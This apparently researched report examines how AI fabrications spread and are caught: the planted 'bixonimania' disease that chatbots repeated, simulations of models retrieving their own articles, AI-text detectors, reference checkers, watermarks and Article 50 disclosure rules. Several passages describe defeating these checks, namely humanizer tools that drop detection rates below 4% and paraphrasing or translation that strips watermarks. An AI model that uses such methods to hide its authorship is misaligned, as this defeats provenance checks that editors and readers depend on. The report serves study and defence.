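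According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, the team published two blog posts on Medium and two papers on a preprint server. One of the papers, *Bixonimania*, by Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep (2024), had fictitious authors as well as a fictitious disease. The lead author's name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, translates roughly as "lying loser". *Bixonimania* has an abstract that reads like a serious trial, with fifty participants split between a control group and a group exposed to blue light for twelve hours a day over four weeks.

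Anyone who read further would have seen that the paper was a joke. Osmanovic Thunström told Feltman, in *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, that the authors worked at a nonexistent university in a nonexistent city. The acknowledgements thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise, and the funders included the Sideshow Bob Foundation. The paper also included a statement that all of it was made up.

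In April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot described bixonimania as "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini attributed it to too much blue light. ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms matched it. Some of these answers followed questions that named the disease, and a chatbot may elaborate on any medical-sounding word a user types. Others followed questions about discoloured eyelids and blue light, which are stronger evidence that the fabrication had spread to the chatbots. Osmanovic Thunström said that chatbots first suggested conditions such as conjunctivitis and allergies, and then bixonimania after the user had ruled those out and mentioned spending a lot of time at a screen.

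She designed the test around training data, particularly Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages that developers use to train models. The dates make retrieval more likely, because the answers came within a few months of the first posts, probably too soon for a newly trained model to have learned about the disease. The answers also came before the server posted the blue-light trial on 6 May, so the blog posts, perhaps with the other preprint, were enough to produce them.

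The fake disease then reached the scientific literature. *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease* reports that three researchers at an Indian medical institute cited the preprints in a paper in *Cureus*, a peer-reviewed journal, which later retracted it. Osmanovic Thunström says the *Cureus* paper described bixonimania as an emerging condition. The researchers can hardly have read the preprints closely, but it isn't known whether they found them through a chatbot, a search engine or another document. The preprint server withdrew the blue-light trial on 10 April 2026, 23 months after posting it.

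Osmanovic Thunström believes that the *Cureus* paper made chatbots state more confidently that the disease was real. That is plausible, since a search would then have found a peer-reviewed article, but the interview doesn't compare answers from before and after publication. The test also has no reported success rate, so a reader can't tell whether chatbots presented the disease as real in most conversations or in a few. The test would be difficult to repeat now, because a chatbot that searches for bixonimania will find news stories about the hoax.

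### When a model retrieves its own writing

Bixonimania was a human invention that machines repeated, but *RAG Collapse* (Druck and Smith, 2026) examines what happens when a model retrieves pages it wrote. RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means answering with the help of retrieved documents.

They collected 1,019 questions that have no single right answer, such as who the best streamers on the video site Twitch are. For each question, they started with the web pages that ChatGPT or Google's AI Overviews had cited in January 2026. In each round of a simulation, a model used the question's sources to answer it ten times. The same model then expanded one or more of the answers into an online article, which became a possible source for the next round. The model was told not to change the answer when writing the article. They ran three versions of the simulation.

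| Simulation | Change after each round | Maximum rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Replace All | The model's articles replace every source | 10 |
| Replace One | One of the model's articles replaces one original source | 20 |
| Search | One article joins a pool, and search software picks the ten most relevant passages | 30 |

Across models from three companies, 1,216 of 1,528 simulations (79.6%) ended in what Druck and Smith call collapse, where the model gives essentially the same response every time. In one experiment, the share of answer pairs that were paraphrases rose from 22% to 89%. As a control, the team ran the process without adding the model's own articles, and the answers varied only as much as random sampling would produce.

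The Twitch question shows how this happens. At first, some streamers appeared in all ten of GPT-5.2's answers and others in only a few. After five rounds of replacing one source at a time, all ten answers named exactly the same people. The streamer xQc went from half of the answers to all of them, while Ninja, who had appeared often at first, disappeared. When Druck and Smith ran the same question nine times, different names survived in different runs.

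Even one article a model had written itself could start the process. The models cited their own articles more often than the original pages, including those written by other AI systems. This preference remained after Druck and Smith accounted for source quality. They suspect that a model favours its own answers in its own style.

None of this measures fabrication. Druck and Smith deliberately left out factual questions, and omitting a real streamer from a list is not a false claim. If the findings extend to fabrications, an invented source in an early article might end up in every answer, but it might just as easily vanish, because much of what survives does so by chance. A model's preference for its own writing could make it more likely to trust its own earlier inventions, but testing this would require planting invented items in these simulations.

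The simulations are also harsher than the real web. Two of them assume that search software always finds the model's articles. In the third, the articles compete with the original pages, but the model keeps adding articles while nobody publishes new human-written pages. Druck and Smith work at Graphite, whose software tracks the prompts people might put to chatbots, and many of their questions compare products, brands and places. Such questions matter to marketers, but their answers also have the most room to vary. The real web also contains more than one model's writing, though answers can converge even when a model reads other models' work. Druck and Smith cite a 2025 simulation by Wang and colleagues in which several models shared a database and their answers grew more alike over time.

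### What nobody has yet seen happen

No one has documented the full cycle, in which a model invents a reference, an author publishes it, another model retrieves it from that paper, and a second author publishes it again. Researchers have observed individual steps. Authors have copied a faulty reference from an earlier paper, but the work it described was real. Chatbots have repeated a planted fictitious disease, and a journal article has cited it, but people, not a model, invented the disease. ChatGPT has vouched for Williamson's paper based on a page that cited it, but Tay had asked about the paper by name. The rest is inferred from the fact that the same reference appears repeatedly.

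The share of invented references that spread at all is also unknown. The largest audit, by Zhao and colleagues, can't measure this share because an invented title may pass as real if several papers have cited it.

Researchers could estimate what share of repeated fabrications are copied or retrieved, rather than reinvented, by starting with those that smaller audits have already confirmed by hand. They would record the exact details of each one and search new papers for the same version over the next few years. For comparison, they would also track unpublished references that the same models had invented in a laboratory. Some of those would turn up in new papers too, through reinvention alone. If the published fabrications turned up more often, copying and retrieval would be the likely reason for the difference.

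## Detecting AI-drafted text and screening for errors

An editor who wants to stop a fabrication before publication can use two kinds of software. Detectors estimate whether a language model wrote a text, while screening tools check parts of its content, usually by looking up the references. A text can pass one test and fail the other, so a detector can't replace a screening tool.

A detector of AI-drafted text doesn't check whether the text is accurate. The conference papers that cited the nonexistent paper in Elsevier's formatting example before ChatGPT existed should pass any good detector, because people wrote them. A detector should also flag a weather report that a model drafted from forecast data, even if every temperature in it is right.

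In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), Russell, Karpinska and colleagues manually reviewed 100 newspaper articles that a detector had labelled AI-generated and 100 that it had labelled human-written. They found at least one hallucinated claim, such as a made-up quotation or a wrong statistic, in 41 of the articles labelled AI-generated and 5 of those labelled human-written.

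An AI label is therefore a useful warning. But of the 186,507 articles the team collected, 91% were labelled human, only 5% AI-generated and the rest mixed. If the two samples are typical, every 10,000 articles include about 215 AI-labelled ones with a hallucinated claim and about 450 human-labelled ones. On those figures, an editor who checked only the AI-labelled articles would miss most of the errors. The estimate of 450 is based on just five articles, though, and the true number could be nearer 200.

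### How detectors work

Most commercial detectors are trained classifiers. Developers collect texts by people and by language models and train a neural network to tell them apart. The network scores each new text, and the detector flags those above a threshold. Pangram, the detector Russell's team used, works this way. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, Pangram's developers also repeatedly train it on difficult human-written examples to reduce false alarms.

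Other detectors use a language model's word predictions to measure how surprising a text is, a quantity called perplexity. Text from a model tends to be less surprising than text from a person. Because an unusual topic can make any text look surprising, Binoculars, a free detector, divides a text's perplexity by a second figure based on how two models' predictions compare. It needs no labelled examples, so its mistakes differ from those of a trained classifier.

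The simplest way to detect AI-drafted text is to count words and punctuation that models overuse. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a Pew Research Center study by Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), did this for web pages published after ChatGPT's release. Between early 2023 and early 2026, em dashes rose from 5.8 to 11.2 per 10,000 words. Constructions like "it's not just X, it's Y" rose from 0.9 to 2.4.

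Such counts can reveal a change across thousands of documents but can't show whether a particular document was AI-drafted, since many people use em dashes. Lists of marker words may also go out of date. The words on Pew's list, which include "delve" and "tapestry", more than doubled in frequency by early 2024 and then hardly changed for two years, while the share of pages that Pew's detector flagged kept rising. Newer models may use those words less.

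### Tests on unedited text

A detector can make two kinds of mistake. Its false positive rate is the share of human texts it flags, and its false negative rate is the share of AI texts it misses. If *s* is the score and *τ* the threshold, then

false positive rate = Pr(*s* ≥ *τ*, given human text)

false negative rate = Pr(*s* < *τ*, given AI text)

Raising a detector's threshold for flagging text as AI-written protects human writers from false accusations but misses more AI text. Jabarian and Imas (2025) suggest in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* that an institution first decide how many false accusations it will tolerate, such as one in 200, and then set the threshold to match.

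A study summarized by BFI, an economics institute at the University of Chicago, tested four detectors on 1,992 human passages written before 2020, from novels, news, blogs, CVs and reviews, and on matching passages from four AI models. Pangram made almost no errors on medium and long passages. GPTZero and Originality.ai wrongly flagged at most 1% of longer human texts, according to the technology news site The Decoder, but did poorly on very short ones. The fourth detector, a free classifier trained on output from the much older GPT-2, was too inaccurate to be useful, wrongly flagging up to 78% of human text, according to the BFI summary.

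Epoch AI tested the June 2026 versions of the three commercial detectors on 495 human passages by 99 authors. It then had three leading models write plain passages from only a short prompt, such as "Write a short story about a lost dog". The models also wrote imitations, for which they were given five passages by one of the authors and told to match the style.

| Detector | Human text flagged | Plain AI text missed | Imitations missed | Scientific imitations missed |
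|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 0% | 10% | 25% |
| GPTZero | 0% | 0.7% | 11% | 24% |
| Originality.ai | 4% | 0.3% | 18% | 29% |

The result for human text is encouraging, and *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) also found no errors by Pangram or GPTZero on 200 human texts. But a detector with no false positives in 495 passages could still have a false-positive rate of about 0.6%, which would mean about 60 false accusations in 10,000 honest submissions. Pangram missed 16 of the 33 scientific passages in which Google's Gemini imitated an author. This is more worrying for journals, since anyone can paste a few old papers into a chatbot and ask for more in the same style.

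Error rates measured on clean test passages may also not apply to messier documents. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) used Open Pangram, a free version of the detector, with a threshold that gave a 1% false positive rate on test passages. On real web pages from before 2022, Open Pangram flagged 4.5% of English pages and 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language. The false flags clustered on particular websites, which suggests that page templates caused many of them. The company's paid detector, Pangram 4, flagged 2 of 20,100 old pages.

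### Edited text and non-native writers

Most of these tests used text written entirely by a person or entirely by a model. Writers often combine their own text with a model's, and then it is less clear what a correct answer would be.

*Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) tested two AI detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, using 642 published abstracts, about half of them from 2013–2015. Neither detector flagged any of the older originals. After Gemini rewrote each abstract, Pangram flagged 64% of the older ones and GPTZero flagged 38%. When Gemini wrote new abstracts from the full articles, Pangram flagged 97% and GPTZero flagged 84%.

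Karr and colleagues call the first kind of change light editing and argue that detectors punish honest writers for it. That overstates the case a little, because their prompt asked for better, more human-sounding prose, which is much more than correcting grammar. A flag on the result correctly indicates that a model chose much of the wording. It can't show whose research and ideas the abstract describes, so a journal that treats it as proof of misconduct may punish someone who did all the work.

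The same team put the AI-written abstracts through Undetectable AI, a "humanizer" that rewords text to fool detectors. Pangram and GPTZero then flagged fewer than 4% of them. Jabarian and Imas had found that Pangram withstood a different humanizer, StealthGPT, so a detector that works against one humanizer may fail against another. A writer who wants to hide AI use therefore has a good chance of succeeding, even though detectors may flag someone who openly polishes a draft with AI.

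Some detectors label partly AI-written text "mixed", but this label is less reliable than the "AI" label. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested Pangram and GPTZero on university application essays written before ChatGPT. Both rarely labeled these essays "AI". Pangram's false positive rate was much higher when "mixed" labels also counted, and GPTZero's was about ten times higher when less confident verdicts also counted. Each applicant submits several essays, so the chance of at least one false flag per applicant is higher than the rate for a single essay.

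The effect of polishing also depends on which model does it. In *AI Text Detectors and the Misclassification of Slightly Polished Arabic Text* (2025), Originality.ai wrongly flagged 8% of human-written Arabic articles. After the lightest of four levels of polishing, it classified 90% of articles correctly when Claude Sonnet 4 had polished them, but only 23% when GPT-4o had.

Evidence on how detectors treat people writing in a second language is mostly old. Bloomberg reported an early finding that detectors classed more than half of essays by non-native English students as AI-generated. Current commercial detectors produce far fewer false positives overall, so that figure probably doesn't apply to them, but none of the newer tests described here measured non-native writers separately. These writers have good reason to use AI for translation and polishing, so a detector might flag them more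 often than native speakers even if it never misclassified their unaided prose.

A detector's flag does little to settle whether AI wrote a text, as a recent dispute shows. In October 2026 the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review after a journalist reported that a commercial detector had flagged nearly all of it. The author denies using AI. The prize had reached no conclusion when Visokay and colleagues wrote about the case. The judges can't determine from a detector's average error rate whether this particular flag is an error.

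### Can people tell?

Some people can recognize AI-drafted text. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust* (2025) compared human readers with several automated detectors. eSchool News (2025) reports that the five readers were experts in both generative AI and language, such as teachers, writers and editors. The articles became harder to identify in stages. OpenAI's o1-Pro wrote the last ones, and the researchers disguised them by replacing phrases that sounded like AI. Pangram, at 99.3% accuracy, was the only detector that beat all five experts.

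Five specialists can't represent the average reviewer, however. Russell and colleagues, summarising this and earlier work, conclude that readers rarely recognise AI text without experience or cues. Even expert readers share the software's limit, because recognising a model's style doesn't show whether a cited reference exists.

### How much AI text the detectors find

Russell and colleagues collected articles from 1,528 American newspapers between June and September 2025. The AI-text detector Pangram labelled 5.2% of them AI-generated and 4.0% mixed. The combined share was 9.3% at papers with a circulation below 100,000 and 1.7% at larger ones. Several of the researchers work for Pangram Labs, which sells the detector, but they tested it on 5,029 opinion pieces from before ChatGPT and it flagged only five, a false positive rate of 0.1%.

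A false-positive rate of 0.1% hardly affects the overall figure, but it matters where AI use is rare. Pangram flagged 0.71% of news articles at the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal*. If it wrongly flags 0.1% of articles there too, about one in seven of those flags is false.

Some cases are hard to classify. Pangram labelled an article in the *Calexico Chronicle* human-written, but the article contained a quotation that appeared to be AI-generated, which the researchers think a source probably sent to the reporter. If the source did issue those words, the quotation is genuine even though a model wrote it.

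Naddaf and Quill cite a 2025 study by Liang and colleagues as evidence of a surge in AI-written manuscripts in computer science. Karr's unaltered abstracts give a rough idea of how common AI writing is in other fields. Pangram flagged 15% of those from 2023–2025, and GPTZero flagged 9%. Pangram's rate ranged from 2% in chemistry to 27% in theology. Bias against theologians' prose probably doesn't explain the high rate in theology, because neither detector flagged any theology abstracts from 2013–2015. But the true differences between fields may be smaller, because each field had only about 80 recent abstracts and Pangram caught fewer of the AI rewrites in chemistry and computer science than in theology.

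Three teams have estimated the AI share of the web. For *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) sampled newly published English pages from the Internet Archive and ran Pangram on the longest paragraph of each. Pew and Visokay's team both used the Common Crawl archive and relied mainly on Open Pangram. Pew reports the share of pages flagged, while Visokay's team uses a statistical model to correct for false positives and missed AI text.

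| Estimate | Pages covered | AI-written or AI-edited |
|---|---|---|
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English pages, mid-2025 | 35% |
| Pew | All English pages, July 2026 | 10% |
| Pew | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release, July 2026 | 35% |
| Visokay and colleagues | English-only pages, August 2026 | 33% |
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages in all languages, August 2026 | 24% |

Some of these differences arise because the estimates cover different sets of pages. The web contains many pages from before ChatGPT, so the AI share of new pages is higher than the share of all pages. Pew's 35% also covers only pages that include a publication date in their code, and only 10% to 15% of pages do.

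The gap between 10% and 33% for all English pages is harder to explain, because the archive and the detector were the same. On test passages, Open Pangram misses about 27% of fully AI-generated English text. Correcting Pew Research Center's 10% for these misses, and for the roughly 1% of pre-ChatGPT pages that the detector flagged, raises it to about 13%. Visokay's team also left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text, which removed 42% of the archive. Pew describes no such minimum. If the same share of Pew's pages were that short and the detector flagged none of them, excluding them would raise the corrected estimate to about 22%.

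The remaining difference may come from the thresholds or from how each team extracted the text. Visokay and colleagues give a 95% interval of 22.9% to 24.4% for all languages, which assumes their model of the detector's errors is right. They can't fully separate a rise in AI text from a change in how well the detector catches text from newer models. Given the gap with Pew, the real uncertainty is much larger than the interval's width of 1.5 percentage points.

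The teams agree more on where AI text appears. Both Pew and Visokay's team found far more of it on .com sites than on .edu or .gov sites. Visokay's team estimates the AI share at 27.5% for sites with the fewest important links to them, such as small-business sites, and 11.6% for the best-connected sites.

All these figures are shares of AI text, not estimates of how much of the web is false. Dolezal and colleagues found no significant correlation between the monthly share of AI text and the rate of false statements over 33 months (−0.19, p = 0.27). That is hard to reconcile with the newspaper results. If web pages resembled Russell's articles, a rise in the AI share from zero to 35% would have raised the share of pages with a hallucinated claim from 5% to about 18%. But Dolezal's team measured the rate of false statements in each month's sample, while Russell's counted articles with at least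 one hallucinated claim. Many web pages may also make few claims that a model could get wrong.

### Matching references before publication

Reference matching directly checks whether cited works exist, regardless of who wrote the text. Xu and colleagues' software, CiteVerifier, splits each reference into title, authors, year and venue. It looks for the title among references it has already checked, then in a computer science database and Google Scholar, and finally on the open web. If it finds no match, a language model reads the reference again in case the software split it wrongly, and the search starts over. A reference passes if its title is more than 90% similar to one the software has found.

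In a trial, only 0.4% of references from real papers scored 90% or less, compared with 50.3% of references that language models wrote. Some of the model-written references that scored above 90% were real works, but the method would also pass a chimeric reference that pairs a real title with invented authors. Xu and colleagues accepted this because they were looking for works that don't exist at all. This gap is serious for a journal because more than half of the invented references that Denny's team confirmed were of this kind.

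A check that compares authors can still miss invented ones. Naser's scoring system gives up to 60 points for the title, 20 for the authors and 20 for the year, and a reference needs 80 to count as confirmed. A reference with a real title, the right year and entirely invented authors therefore passes. A stricter rule would catch it but would also reject more genuine references with incomplete details, and İlter's re-audit showed that such false alarms can easily outnumber the invented references.

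Naser also trained a classifier to detect hallucinated references from their text alone. Given a real reference and one hallucinated by a model not represented in its training data, the classifier would correctly identify the hallucinated one about 83% of the time. That might help an editor decide which references to check first, but it is far too inaccurate to justify rejecting a paper.

Publishers now use reference matching on submissions but report the results differently. Elena Vicario, head of research integrity at the publisher Frontiers, told Naddaf and Quill that Frontiers' software flags possible reference problems in about 5% of manuscripts. These include citations of retracted or irrelevant work, and some flagged references turn out to be fine, so the 5% is not the share of manuscripts with invented references.

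Alison Johnston, co-lead editor of the *Review of International Political Economy*, reported rejecting a quarter of about 100 submissions in January 2026 because of fake references, a much higher figure than the one from Frontiers. Plagiarism software normally finds text that matches published work, but she uses it to find references that match only partly, then checks those by hand. Her figure is for confirmed cases, but it covers one journal for one month, so the two figures can't be compared directly.

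The machine learning conference ICLR screened on a larger scale, using GPTZero's software to check more than 700,000 citations in submissions to its 2026 conference. The software flagged 9,000 citations (about 1.3%) for human review, and about 1,000 manuscripts contained at least one flagged citation. The organisers rejected manuscripts in which they confirmed hallucinated references but wouldn't say how many they rejected, so outsiders can't calculate how often the software was right.

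False alarms can occur because journals format references in many ways and a database's record may not match the publisher's page. Naddaf and Quill checked suspicious publications by hand but could not resolve some of them, because those publications cited regional journals in languages other than English. A rule that automatically rejects flagged papers would therefore do the most harm to authors who cite such journals.

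Screening still adds a check on references that peer review rarely provides. In a survey by Xu and colleagues, 76.7% of reviewers said they don't check references thoroughly, and 70.2% of all respondents strongly supported automated checks.

### Checking whether a source supports a claim

Reference matching can't detect a misrepresented source. Software that does so has to find the cited work, locate the relevant passage and compare it with the sentence that cites it. Some publishers' tools already flag references that seem irrelevant, which is easier. The real article on sexually transmitted infections that the US health department may have meant to cite would seem relevant to a notice about teenage pregnancy until someone checked which age group it studied.

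The software that Fan and colleagues built for their benchmark attempts to check whether a source supports a claim, but about 12% of its verdicts differed from those of human checkers. It also needs the source's full text, and many articles are behind paywalls. With only an abstract, it can't distinguish an unsupported claim from one that is supported elsewhere in the paper.

If a journal used software with the same disagreement rate to check a paper with 40 cited claims, an editor could expect about five disputed verdicts. Some would wrongly flag claims and others would miss errors, and the editor would have to read the sources to find out which.

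## Provenance labels and disclosure

A provenance label comes from someone who knows how a text was produced, either the person who published it or the company whose model drafted it, whereas detectors and reference checkers work from the finished text. The label can be a statement by the author, a signed record attached to a file, or a statistical watermark in the choice of words.

### Statements and signed records

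The simplest label is a statement from the author, such as "I used ChatGPT to draft the summary." It needs no special software, and any reader can see it, but the author has to be willing to write it. Deloitte did not disclose that it had used an OpenAI model for its Australian report until it issued the corrected version, after a reader had found the invented references.

A signed record is harder to fake. The main standard is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, which maintains it. The software that produces a file calculates a hash, a short code that changes if anything in the file changes. It puts the hash in a note with details such as the program's name and signs the note with a secret key. Anyone can confirm who signed the note and that nobody has altered the file since. Anthropic says in *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) that it attaches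 such notes to images and other supported files that Claude produces or processes. OpenAI has added them to generated images since 2024.

The record is stored in the file, though, so it stays behind when someone copies three paragraphs from a PDF into an email or a newspaper's publishing system. A chatbot's reply often has no file to attach a record to. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) acknowledges that free-form text cannot carry metadata, and calls for signed records only where the format supports them.

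Even an intact signature doesn't show that the content is accurate. News-USA Today could have put valid signatures on its stories quoting nonexistent EFF experts.

### The arithmetic of a watermark

A watermark survives copying because it is in the words themselves. At each step, a language model has several reasonable next words and normally picks one at random. In a simple scheme that Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed in 2023, a secret key and the preceding word divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words, and the software nudges the model towards green. One green word proves nothing, but a detector with the key can find the pattern across 500 or 1,000 words, as Stan (2026) explains in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks*.

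Suppose that half of all words count as green by chance. An unmarked text of *n* words should then contain about *n*/2 green ones, with a standard deviation of √*n*/2. If it contains *g*, the test score is

z = (*g* − *n*/2) ÷ (√*n*/2)

An unmarked text of 200 words is expected to contain 100 green words, with a standard deviation of √50, or about 7.1. A text with 130 green words scores z = (130 − 100)/√50 = 4.2. Fewer than one unmarked text in 50,000 would score that high, so this is strong evidence of a watermark.

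If an editor then reworks the passage and only 110 green words remain, z falls to 1.4. About one unmarked text in 13 scores at least that high, so the mark is no longer evident. A word's colour depends on the word before it, so replacing one word redraws the colours of two. Cutting the surplus from 30 to 10 means redrawing about two thirds of the colours, which takes roughly 67 scattered replacements, or about a third of the 200 words.

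A longer text can compensate for a weaker watermark. A text that is 55% green scores 1.4 at 200 words but 4.2 at 1,800. This fits later work by Kirchenbauer and colleagues, who found that a watermark could survive paraphrasing but that confident detection sometimes needed considerably more text, according to Adobe Experience League's summary.

A single reference is much too short to test for a watermark. If 65% of its 30 words were green, the same share as in the unedited passage, it would score only 1.6. So a watermark can't show that a model supplied one invented reference in an otherwise human-written paper.

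### SynthID-Text in Gemini and Claude

The best-known watermark in commercial use is SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind described in *Nature* in 2024 and Google uses in its Gemini models. It chooses each word using a number derived from the key and the preceding few words instead of a random number, so it doesn't permanently favour particular words. Anthropic compares this to a board game in which the players take their moves from the digits of pi instead of rolling a die. The moves look just as random, but someone who knows pi can recognise them afterwards.

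Google DeepMind tested the method on live Gemini traffic and found no significant difference between users' ratings of watermarked and unwatermarked answers. This is good evidence that the watermark doesn't noticeably harm the writing, but it doesn't show how often a detector can still find the watermark after people edit the text.

Claude's watermark is a version of SynthID-Text. Stan reported that marking began on 2 August 2026, but in a post on 14 August Anthropic referred to future models and promised to add the mark to older ones over the following months. Anthropic applies the mark worldwide because it has no durable way to limit it by region. OpenAI chose a narrower approach. Southern (2026), in *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In*, reported in October that the company would mark text from ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex in the EU, and let developers who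 build on its models opt in. A brief that an American lawyer drafts with ChatGPT may therefore carry no mark, and most of the cases in Charlotin's database are American.

Watermarks work poorly on some of the writing where fabrications matter most. They depend on choices between equally good words, and factual passages offer fewer such choices. Anthropic points out that only "Mathematica" fits after "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called *Principia*".

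People can also remove the mark deliberately. Xia Han and colleagues, in *Robustness Assessment and Enhancement of Text Watermarking for Google's SynthID* (2025), found that paraphrasing a text, or translating it into another language and back, made SynthID-Text much harder to detect. According to CREATe, developer Guillaume Meyer has released a tool that he says strips the mark from Claude's text. Monash Lens' *It’s not cheating, it’s quiet efficiency* warns that a few simple synonyms could be enough. A long text would probably take more than that, given how many replacements the worked example needed, and Anthropic expects light editing to leave some of the mark. OpenAI's tests also showed that editing can weaken its watermark. In *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, OpenAI calls the technology early, with "significant limitations", and says it is giving researchers access to detection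 first.

Detecting the mark shows only that Claude was probably involved, not whether it wrote the text or heavily edited it. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) notes that even proofreading can trigger a detection. Anthropic considers that less likely because Claude chooses few words when it proofreads, but a translation carries the full mark because Claude chooses every word. A researcher who writes a paper in Portuguese and has Claude translate it will therefore get the same test result as someone who asked Claude to write the paper.

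A negative watermark check also does not rule out AI, because each company's key detects only its own models. An editor would have to query Anthropic, Google and OpenAI separately, and would still miss text from a model that someone ran on their own computer with the watermark switched off. Companies that signed the Commission's code have until 2 February 2027 to make their detectors work together, according to PPC Land (2026).

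### The law in December 2026

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that make AI systems to ensure that software can recognise the output as artificial. Those who use the systems professionally, whom the law calls deployers, must visibly label deepfakes and certain published texts.

Both duties have applied since 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments that came into force six days earlier, delayed the rules for high-risk AI, but The DPO Centre notes that it didn't postpone the main duties in Article 50. The one concession, which has now ended, gave makers of AI systems already on the market before 2 August until 2 December to add machine-readable marks. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, violations can cost up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

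The code of practice turns the makers' duty into technical steps. It is voluntary, and the European Commission (2026) counted about 190 signatories by the end of July, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Signatories must watermark free-form text longer than 200 tokens (words or word fragments). They must also offer a free detector, but they may restrict its use on such text to verified experts, such as journalists, fact-checkers and researchers, because the results are less reliable. Ordinary readers may therefore be unable to check a text themselves.

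California's AI Transparency Act came into force on the same day as Article 50, according to CREATe. It requires large providers to offer detection tools and to embed information about origin in AI-generated images, video and audio. But CEPA points out that it doesn't cover text, so it doesn't apply to an invented reference in a court filing. The United States has no federal watermarking requirement.

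China has the broadest rules of the three. Since September 2025, it has required both a visible notice and a hidden metadata label on AI-generated text, images and sound. Platforms must check for the hidden label and warn users about posts that seem to be AI-generated. But pasting plain text into a post removes the metadata, as it does a C2PA record, so the platform has to rely on the user's declaration or its own detection software.

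### The EU exception for reviewed text

The EU's visible-label rule covers text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, including politics, health, justice and science. A publisher needs no label if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. Most newspapers, journals and government departments could meet these conditions.

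Stan summarises the result as a law that lets a wholly AI-written article appear without a label if a named human signs it off. The European Commission's guidelines (2026) set a higher formal standard. They define review as a deliberate examination of the substance by someone who knows the subject, with fact-checking as the minimum. Editorial control must include ensuring that sources are trustworthy. A spell-check, an automated review or a quick approval doesn't count, and the exception no longer applies if anyone uses AI to make a substantive change after the sign-off. The guidelines aren't binding, as Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update* notes, but they are meant to shape how national authorities enforce the law.

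A publisher that met this standard would catch many of the fabrications described in the case reports. Looking up seven footnotes about teenage pregnancy, for example, is ordinary fact-checking.

It is hard to prove that anyone reviewed a text. Media companies that sign the code may rely on their existing editorial procedures. Other signatories have to name who is responsible and describe how they organise reviews, but they don't have to document the review of each text. If an authority finds an invented quotation in an unlabelled article, it may be unable to tell whether the editor missed the quotation during a review or never reviewed the article.

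The guidelines also give academic peer review as an example of human review. But most reviewers don't check references thoroughly, as Xu and colleagues' survey showed. A journal could therefore believe in good faith that it qualifies for the exception even though nobody has looked up the sources.

Some of this writing falls outside the rule. The Commission's examples exclude a consultant's advice to a client on regulatory compliance, because the consultant doesn't publish it. If a European ministry later published a report like Deloitte's, it isn't clear whether the firm that used the AI or the ministry that published the report would have to label it. A court filing is probably outside the rule too, because it is written to persuade a judge rather than to inform the public.

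There is still a good argument for the exception. If every text a model had touched needed a label, readers would soon see labels nearly everywhere and learn little from them. Under the EU rule, a label on a news story should usually mean that no competent person has checked it, which is far more useful to know than whether a model helped with the wording. The exception also gives publishers a reason to review their text, and that reason is stronger if they face penalties when a supposedly reviewed text turns out to be wrong.

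It may also be hard to keep track of who wrote what. *Transparency as Architecture* (2026) argues that tracking provenance isn't feasible in fact-checking systems where editors and models repeatedly revise the same text. A publisher that can't reconstruct the order of the revisions can't easily show that a person made the last substantive change.

### How many authors disclose

Academic journals required disclosure before the EU did, but few authors comply. *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025; published in *PNAS* in February 2026) examined 5,114 journals and more than 5.2 million papers. It found that 70% of the journals had adopted AI policies, most of which required disclosure. AI-assisted writing still increased sharply, with no significant difference between journals with and without a policy.

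That comparison is weak evidence against disclosure rules, because a rule that allows AI and asks authors to mention it could work perfectly without changing how much they use it. He and Bu's other result is stronger evidence. They searched the full text of 164,000 publications, and of the 75,000 published since 2023, only 76 (about 0.1%) explicitly disclosed AI use.

The 0.1% figure understates compliance, because many of the other authors had nothing to disclose. Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed* (2026) reports a better measure, one disclosure for every 40 papers that He and Bu suspected of involving AI use. If all 76 disclosures were in suspected papers, He and Bu suspected about 3,000 papers, or 4% of the total. They may have missed many more, since Pangram flagged 15% of the recent abstracts that Karr and colleagues collected, so the true disclosure rate could be lower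 than one in 40.

The disclosure rate rose from 0.01% of papers in early 2023 to 0.43% in the first quarter of 2025. The data are too old to show whether it has continued to rise.

Some authors who didn't disclose their AI use broke no rule. In *The Scientist*, Bradford quotes a critic, Glynn, who wants publishers to stop exempting "light editing" from disclosure because nobody can say where it ends. An author who asked a chatbot to improve every sentence might honestly believe that the exemption applied. Authors may also stay silent because they fear stigma, and He and Bu's data can't separate the two reasons. Russell and colleagues found that American newspapers rarely disclose AI use either.

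Because so few papers disclose AI drafting, readers can infer almost nothing from the absence of a statement. If 15% of papers contain AI-drafted prose and 0.1% say so, then 14.9% of the papers without a statement still contain it.

### How readers react to a label

Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made*, ran two experiments in which 4,976 people in the United States and Britain judged news headlines, some of which carried an AI label. The label made people rate a headline as less accurate and less worth sharing, whether it was true or false and whether a person or a model had written it. The effect was about a third as large as that of labelling a headline false, so people didn't simply equate AI with falsehood. They tended to assume that a model had written the labelled items entirely, with no human supervision.

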